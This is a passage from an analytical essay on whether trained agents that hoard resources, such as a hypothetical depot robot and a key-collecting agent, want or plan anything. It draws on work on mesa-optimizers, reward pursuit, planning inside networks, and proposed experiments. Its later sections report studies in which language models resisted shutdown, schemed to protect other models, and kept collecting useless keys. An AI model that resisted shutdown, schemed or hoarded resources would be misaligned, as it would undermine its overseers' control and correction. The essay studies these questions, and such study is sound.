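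The key collector can't pass the devaluation test, because it has no input that could show that chests are worthless and its weights no longer change. Its test mazes also came close to a devaluation experiment on the last few keys. The picture showed more keys than chests, so the extra keys had no use, but the agent went for them anyway. It may have had a habit of approaching keys, or it may have valued keys for themselves, in which case the number of chests would make no difference to it. Only a drop in the value of keys could distinguish these explanations, and a fixed network that sees one picture at a time can't register such a drop. On this account, that inability is the reason to deny that the agent wants keys. The same reasoning applies to the depot robot, whose weights were also fixed before it started work.

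### Whether reward becomes the thing wanted

On a reward-based theory of desire, to want something is to treat it as a reward, so that getting it strengthens whatever led to it. This theory is the most favourable to the idea that reinforcement learning produces wanting, because the method consists of learning from reward. An agent in training would want opened chests, because those change its weights, but it would not want keys, however many it gathered. Once its developers deployed it without the reward, nothing would work as a reward for it any more, so it would want nothing.

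The theory's conditions for desire may also be too weak. In the depot, a program outside the robot counts deliveries and adjusts the robot's weights, and the robot need not represent deliveries as good. If a theory of desire requires the agent itself to represent what it wants, learning from reward is not quite enough for desire.

Turner, who worked on the POWER theorems, has since argued that trained agents usually do not pursue reward. He starts from the update rule, which only strengthens whatever led to a reward. Suppose the designers give the reward by pressing a button that the robot could also reach. Training strengthened the parts of the network that dealt with batteries and parcels. If the robot never pressed the button during training, no update strengthened a tendency to press it, so its training gives it no particular reason to start.

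Selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. In the depot, every reward comes with a parcel leaving, so a robot that aims to get parcels out does as well as one that aims at reward. Soares makes a similar point about evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control.

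Another reply cites theorems that guarantee certain algorithms will reach the policy with the highest return. Those theorems assume that the agent tries every action often enough, including pressing the button. Turner answers that real agents don't explore like that, and that an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself.

His argument covers model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, such as proximal policy optimization, the method that trained the key collector. He expects much the same of other methods but is less sure. He has conceded that language models are a harder case, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about it. A choice between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task would provide evidence. An agent that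 reliably took the reward would be pursuing it.

Trained agents may still want things. Turner's own example is an agent that comes to care about putting rubbish away. The argument is only that maximising reward does not imply wanting reward, so a key collector could still want keys.

Byrnes thinks some agents have desires in a more literal sense. He means model-based systems whose programmers build in a learned model of the world, a learned estimate of how good each situation is, and a planner that chooses actions by consulting both. He compares such a system to an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent gives some event 10 points of desire and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The demon doesn't understand the world, so the desires it produces can be inconsistent.

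Like Turner, Byrnes expects that such an agent will usually be trying to do something other than maximise reward, partly because its desires change only when a reward comes as a surprise. For example, a child learns early that sweets are rewarding. When the child later learns that sweets are rewarding because they cause certain signals in the brain, the signals predict no reward that the sweets didn't already predict, so the child doesn't come to desire the signals. Byrnes allows that an agent may also end up with some desire for reward.

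Byrnes defines desires broadly, as everything that leads an agent to do one thing when it could have done another. That definition alone would give the broken depot robot a desire to stand still. His account avoids this result because he also requires desires to be working parts of the agent, which he contrasts with merely acting as if it had them. In the systems he describes, a programmer could point to where the estimates are stored in memory.

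A depot robot of this kind might have learned its value estimates in a setting where every battery was useful. It might then correctly predict that a sixth battery would go unused and still take it, because its stored estimate put a high value on having a battery. Such a robot would have something that deserves to be called a desire for batteries. Experimenters could test this by lowering the estimate and seeing whether the robot stopped taking the extra battery. A robot that planned to the end of the shift and counted only deliveries would have no such desire.

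The key collector also had a learned value estimate, but the estimate was used only in training. In CoinRun, a network trained the same way went straight past the positions to which it assigned the highest value. A value estimate that plays no part in choosing actions isn't a desire in Byrnes's sense. He grants that a model-free network might still develop the ability to plan ahead, depending on its architecture. Finding out whether one has done so requires looking inside it.

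The table shows what each account implies about whether the two agents want anything after training. These implications don't extend to consciousness, since a system could meet any of these conditions without feeling anything.

| Account | What wanting requires | Key collector | Depot robot that clears the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising some reward function | Nothing more | Yes, like everything else | Yes, like everything else |
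| Intentional stance | Beliefs and desires predict the behaviour better than a mechanical description | Mostly yes, with trouble over the keys in its inventory | Borderline, like a thermostat |
| Soares | The same outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles | To some degree | Unknown without new obstacles |
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal explains the path better than a rule for reacting | Not calculated | Doubtful, because the rule is so short |
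| Kenton and colleagues | The policy would change if actions had different effects | No; the training process qualifies, but treats keys as a means | No; the training process qualifies, and treats batteries as an end only if the reward pays for them |
| Outcome devaluation | The behaviour stops when the outcome loses its value, without retraining | No | No |
| Reward-based desire | The thing wanted works as a reward in learning | No; at most it wanted opened chests during training | No; at most it wanted deliveries during training |
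| Byrnes | A stored estimate of desirability guides the choice between plans | Not by design | Not by design, though a planning version could qualify |

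## Does bad specification explain hoarding without desire?

Those who attribute hoarding to bad specification do not need to decide which of these accounts of wanting is correct. If a badly chosen objective fully explains an agent's hoarding, there is nothing left for a desire to explain.

SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned*, a news article about ROME, gives a popular version of this explanation. According to the article, AI agents "don't have intentions or desires", but their training encourages them to try actions and rewards some of those actions. If the reward doesn't quite match what people want, the agent can stumble into something odd, such as mining.

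*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful case against describing AI systems in mental terms. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts relied heavily on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's best-known "sentence" was a string of 16 signs that repeatedly requested an orange, with no grammar. He may simply have learned that more signing brought the treat sooner.

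Summerfield and colleagues conclude from this history that researchers should not attribute behaviour to complex mental processes if a simpler explanation is available. But they don't claim that AI agents lack goals. They list badly specified rewards among the reasons to think that scheming is possible, and mention accumulating resources as one form it could take. Unlike SlashGear, which treats a bad reward as a reason to deny that an agent has goals, they treat it as one way an agent might acquire harmful ones.

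The simpler explanation of Nim's signing dropped the claim that he used grammar, but it still assumed that he wanted the orange.

### The argument and its first two premises

The specification explanation is strongest as an argument with four premises:

1. Training selects policies by the specified reward and constraints.
2. Where agents hoard, the reward or constraints departed from what the designers intended.
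3. That departure explains the hoarding.
4. Behaviour with such an explanation needs no reasoning or desire.

The conclusion is that hoarding is no sign of either.

The first premise fits the depot robot, whose weights change only in response to its return. It fits language models less well, because they do most of their learning from text. A defender can reply that developers specify the objective of predicting text too. But the text describes people who plan, save and stockpile, and Summerfield and colleagues expect models to be able to copy and generalise the strategies people use to gain resources. Knowing the objective isn't enough to tell whether training on such text produces a model that only repeats the words or one that has learned to choose as those people do.

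The agents that collected useless keys and shields are counterexamples to the second premise, unless its defenders count the choice of training situations as part of the specification. But with hindsight, designers can nearly always think of a situation that would have discouraged the hoarding. If leaving it out counts as bad specification, then every case of hoarding involves bad specification by definition, and the premise can't be false. It also can't help predict which agents will hoard, because the designers of well-behaved agents left situations out too.

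Defenders can avoid this by counting only the situations that designers should have expected. The premise then covers many cases of excess, but not the woodcutting agent's.

### How a policy arose and how it works

Suppose the designers train two depot robots with the bonus of 0.1 for each battery taken. The first robot learns a fixed rule of taking a battery whenever it has a step to spare. The second learns to predict how the shift would go under several plans and follows the one with the most batteries and deliveries. Both clear the shelf. The bonus explains equally well why training produced each robot, but it doesn't explain how either one works.

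Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A designer searches through possible bottle caps for one that keeps water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the reward it was trained on.

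The bottle cap is a good example for defenders of the specification explanation, since it serves a purpose without pursuing one. But a mesa-optimizer would have the same kind of history as any other trained network, so someone who inferred from that history alone that a network pursues nothing would be wrong about a mesa-optimizer. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues presented mesa-optimizers as a possibility and described the conditions that produce them as very poorly understood.

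Byrnes makes a related point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agent and the process that edits its desires together form a system that maximises reward, while the agent itself acts on desires. The agent can therefore have desires even if the system as a whole is accurately described in terms of reward.

Defenders can answer that the history is often all we need, because removing the bonus takes away the incentive for surplus pick-ups however the robot works. This is a good answer if the depot stays as it was in training. But if the designers moved the shelf to another room, the robot with the fixed rule might wait where the shelf used to be, while the one that plans might look for it.

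### When a clearer instruction ends the behaviour

The best evidence for the third premise would be a case where people corrected the specification and the behaviour stopped. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes one, although it concerns shutdown rather than hoarding. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models resist being shut down mid-task. Google DeepMind studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and found that the resistance stopped when the prompt stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority.

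This is strong evidence that an unclear instruction caused the resistance in that model. It is evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but not against the model having reasoned about what to do. The team concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. As with Nim, the simpler explanation replaced one goal with another.

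Other models responded less consistently. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, whose behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a prompt that put allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Stricter prompts reduced resistance in most cases, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 percent. A model that resists despite such a prompt may have misunderstood it, failed to act on it or given more weight to something else, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

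A similar dispute concerns models that protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. Song, whose team ran the experiments on protecting other models, replied that the team's prompts had not stressed it either.

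### Squirrels and the simplest explanation

Evolution explains why squirrels store nuts, since those that stored food were more likely to survive the winter. This explanation doesn't settle whether a squirrel wants the nut it is burying. The fourth premise would let us conclude from it that the squirrel needs no desire, and that inference is plainly unjustified.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) also use the squirrel as an example in *Reward is enough*, which proposes that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that a squirrel that maximises its food needs to plan where to hide nuts and remember where they are. On this view, an agent would come to plan because of reward. Glukhov (2022) rejects the proposal and argues that reward maximisation is not enough to explain abilities such as knowledge, learning and perception. If he is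 right, reward leaves much of an agent's behaviour unexplained. Neither position supports the fourth premise.

In laboratory experiments, jays adapt what they store and where they store it to their future needs, and they remember what they hid, where and when. Brea and Gerstner (2019) note that this behaviour is well studied but that little is known about the algorithms and neural processes that produce it. Their proposed model includes hidden variables for hunger.

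Defenders can reasonably reply that we believe squirrels want food because they get hungry, have brains somewhat like ours and pursue food in many ways. Storing nuts adds little to that evidence, and a depot robot has none of those three features. If the bonus is enough to explain why the robot takes eight batteries, we don't need to suppose that it also wants them.

Suppose that every robot trained with the bonus takes all eight batteries, and that 10 percent of these robots plan ahead while the others follow a fixed rule. After watching one robot take all eight, we should still put the probability that it plans at 10 percent. The argument is therefore right that hoarding isn't evidence of planning, but hoarding isn't evidence against planning either.

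Now suppose the shelf moves to another room, and 80 percent of the planners find it but only 2 percent of the rule-followers do. If a robot finds the shelf, the probability that it plans rises to about 82 percent. The bonus and the training are the same as before.

Parsimony helps us choose between explanations that answer the same question. "The bonus rewarded surplus batteries" and "the robot plans to collect batteries" answer different ones, because the first explains why training produced a hoarder and the second explains how the hoarder works. The alternative to planning is that the robot follows a fixed rule. For the ordinary depot robot, a fixed rule is simpler and sufficient, so we should assume it until we have other evidence. If an agent gets past one new obstacle after another, explaining its behavior takes more and more rules, and planning may become the simpler explanation.

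Some people combine the two kinds of explanation. *We need to RL less*, an online post about hacking by AI agents in 2026, blames reinforcement learning for the incidents and also attributes one of them to a model's "overwhelming desire" to complete its task. The post may be wrong about the desire, but the two explanations don't contradict each other.

### Planning inside a trained network

An agent could reason without wanting anything in a richer sense, so whether hoarders reason is a separate question. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban has shown that learning from reward can produce more than habits. This refutes, as a general rule, one version of the claim that hoarders don't reason.

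In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without being given a model of how the board changes. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

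The researchers first used probes to look for plans. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, these were trained to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes performed far better than similar ones given only the board, and the moves they decoded usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

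The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In some levels, it first planned an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

Finally, they tested whether the plans affected behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route. As a baseline, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

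| Change to the network's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, directions from the probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, directions from the probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The effects of the random changes varied widely, so the comparison is less certain for the box's route in the first layer. The comparison is clear for both routes in the third layer.

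Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Some channels (grids of internal activity that cover the board) store future moves in particular directions. Connections between them extend a route forward from a box and backward from a target. At an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can form. When the researchers wiped the stored activity of the 59 channels that held routes, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Wiping 37 of these channels at random lowered it by 41.3 percent, while wiping the 37 channels that didn't hold routes lowered it by 10.5 percent. They found similar results in four more networks.

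If reasoning requires language or reflection, a defender could correctly object that activity spreading across a grid is not reasoning. But an agent that doesn't reason in that sense could still foresee a shortage and store batteries for it. When people call hoarding mindless, much of what they mean is that the agent lacks this kind of foresight.

These results don't show that any hoarding agent plans. Players do badly at Sokoban if they don't think ahead, while a fixed rule is enough to clear a shelf. The Sokoban network can also compute several times before each move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different game and in a different type of network, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

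Planning doesn't establish what an agent wants, either. To erase a blocked route, an agent only has to check whether the route is possible. A mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, would also have to represent an objective and search for plans that score well on it.

### A place for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for an objective inside one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, which had trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions based on three measures of distance were right about whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network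 pursues more than one goal, depending on the situation.

About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the junction between the two routes changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

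Mini and colleagues say they found goal representations in the network. But their edits to its activity may have changed where the network located the cheese without changing how strongly cheese attracted it. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Similarly, warming a thermostat's sensor changes what the heater does by changing the measured temperature, while the target temperature stays the same.

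The Sokoban network stores a planned route, whereas a stored location can guide the maze agent without any plan. The key collector may similarly contain channels that track keys. Finding them would help explain how it steers, but researchers would still have to check whether anything in it assigns a value to keys.

### An experiment to decide a case

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to run the depot would be a good subject for a decisive experiment, because it can read instructions and researchers can inspect its weights. The researchers would start with several copies of the same model and measure how many batteries each took before training.

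The first test trains half the copies with the stock bonus of 0.1 per battery and half without it. Each pick-up carries an energy penalty of 0.01, so without the bonus, taking five batteries is better than taking eight. If only the copies with the bonus learn to clear the shelf, the bonus caused the hoarding. This wouldn't show whether those copies want batteries, because the copies without the bonus are different agents.

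In the second test, the model is clearly told to take no more than five batteries, even if others are available. The researchers should also ask it to repeat the limit, since a model that can't has not understood it. Summerfield and colleagues warn about menacing cover stories, suggesting that a model with contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver just as it does between finishing a task and shutting down. The researchers could therefore repeat the test with paper cups instead of batteries. If the model also takes too many cups, taking too many batteries has little to do with power.

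In the third test, the researchers make the resource useless but do not retrain the model. They tell it that the delivery carts now have their own batteries and that pick-ups no longer count toward its score. They must mention both, because a model trained with the bonus would otherwise still have a reason to collect the resource.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this third test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They put GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, in small mazes where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key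 in 67.3 percent of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would have collected it in about half.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal doesn't always override this association. That would be a habit learned from training text, and it wouldn't require a desire for keys. Some pick-ups may also have been accidental. A useless object without such associations, like a stone, would be a good control.

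In the fourth test, researchers would search the network for activity that represents how valuable batteries are, separately from where they are or how many remain. They would then lower that represented value and check that the model could still count the batteries correctly. They would use random changes of the same size as a baseline, as in Sokoban.

| Test | If the hoarding stops | If the hoarding continues |
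|---|---|---|
| Train without the reward for stock | The reward caused it, but how the agent works remains open | It has another cause, such as earlier training or a later use for batteries |
| State the limit | The agent can follow a limit it had lacked or misread | Unclear instructions are not the whole cause, if the agent can repeat the limit |
| Make batteries useless | The agent took them for what they led to | The agent has a habit or values batteries for themselves |
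| Lower the value inside the network | A stored value was guiding the choice | The agent follows a rule, or the researchers changed the wrong thing |

The specification explanation would be strongest if the hoarding depended on the bonus, continued after batteries became useless, and came from a direct link from seeing a battery to taking it. If the hoarding depended on the bonus but stopped as soon as batteries became useless, the third premise would be true and the fourth false. The bad reward would have produced an agent that takes account of what batteries are for. If the hoarding continued until the researchers lowered a stored value, the bad reward would have given the agent something like a desire for batteries.

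Failing to find anything inside the network would be weak evidence. Arghal and colleagues could read a rough map of the maze from their model's activity, and they predicted its first move correctly 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. But the model's behaviour changed only when they altered the activity in all layers at once, not in a single layer, so information that researchers can read in one layer doesn't necessarily drive behaviour from there.

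### What depends on the answer

The cause of the hoarding determines which repair to try. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the programmers' intention and the training objective the outer alignment problem. They call the gap between the training objective and a mesa-optimizer's objective the inner alignment problem. In one of their examples, an agent trained to reach doors that were all red may later go to other red objects. Here, as with the surplus keys, more varied training might help where a better reward would not.

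If the bonus caused the hoarding in the depot, the designers should drop it. If the robot formed its habit when batteries were scarce, they should vary the number of batteries in training. For a language model that misread its limit, a clearer instruction may be enough. If the model has learned to value batteries, an instruction could work in the depot but fail somewhere the designers hadn't tested.

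Designers must choose constraints more carefully when the agent can plan. If a cap covers only the batteries a robot is holding, the robot can still store more in the locker beside the shelf. A robot with a fixed rule will do this only if training happened to reward it, while a robot that plans might work it out on its first day.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that an agent's tendencies matter as well as its abilities. They say a model that can do harm but has no tendency to do so poses a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but not to wait for the results before protecting the shelf. The other robots lose 1.5 when three batteries are missing, whether the robot that took them followed a rule, misread an instruction or wanted them. A lock that never releases a sixth battery would prevent that loss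 in all these cases, though some parcels would be late.
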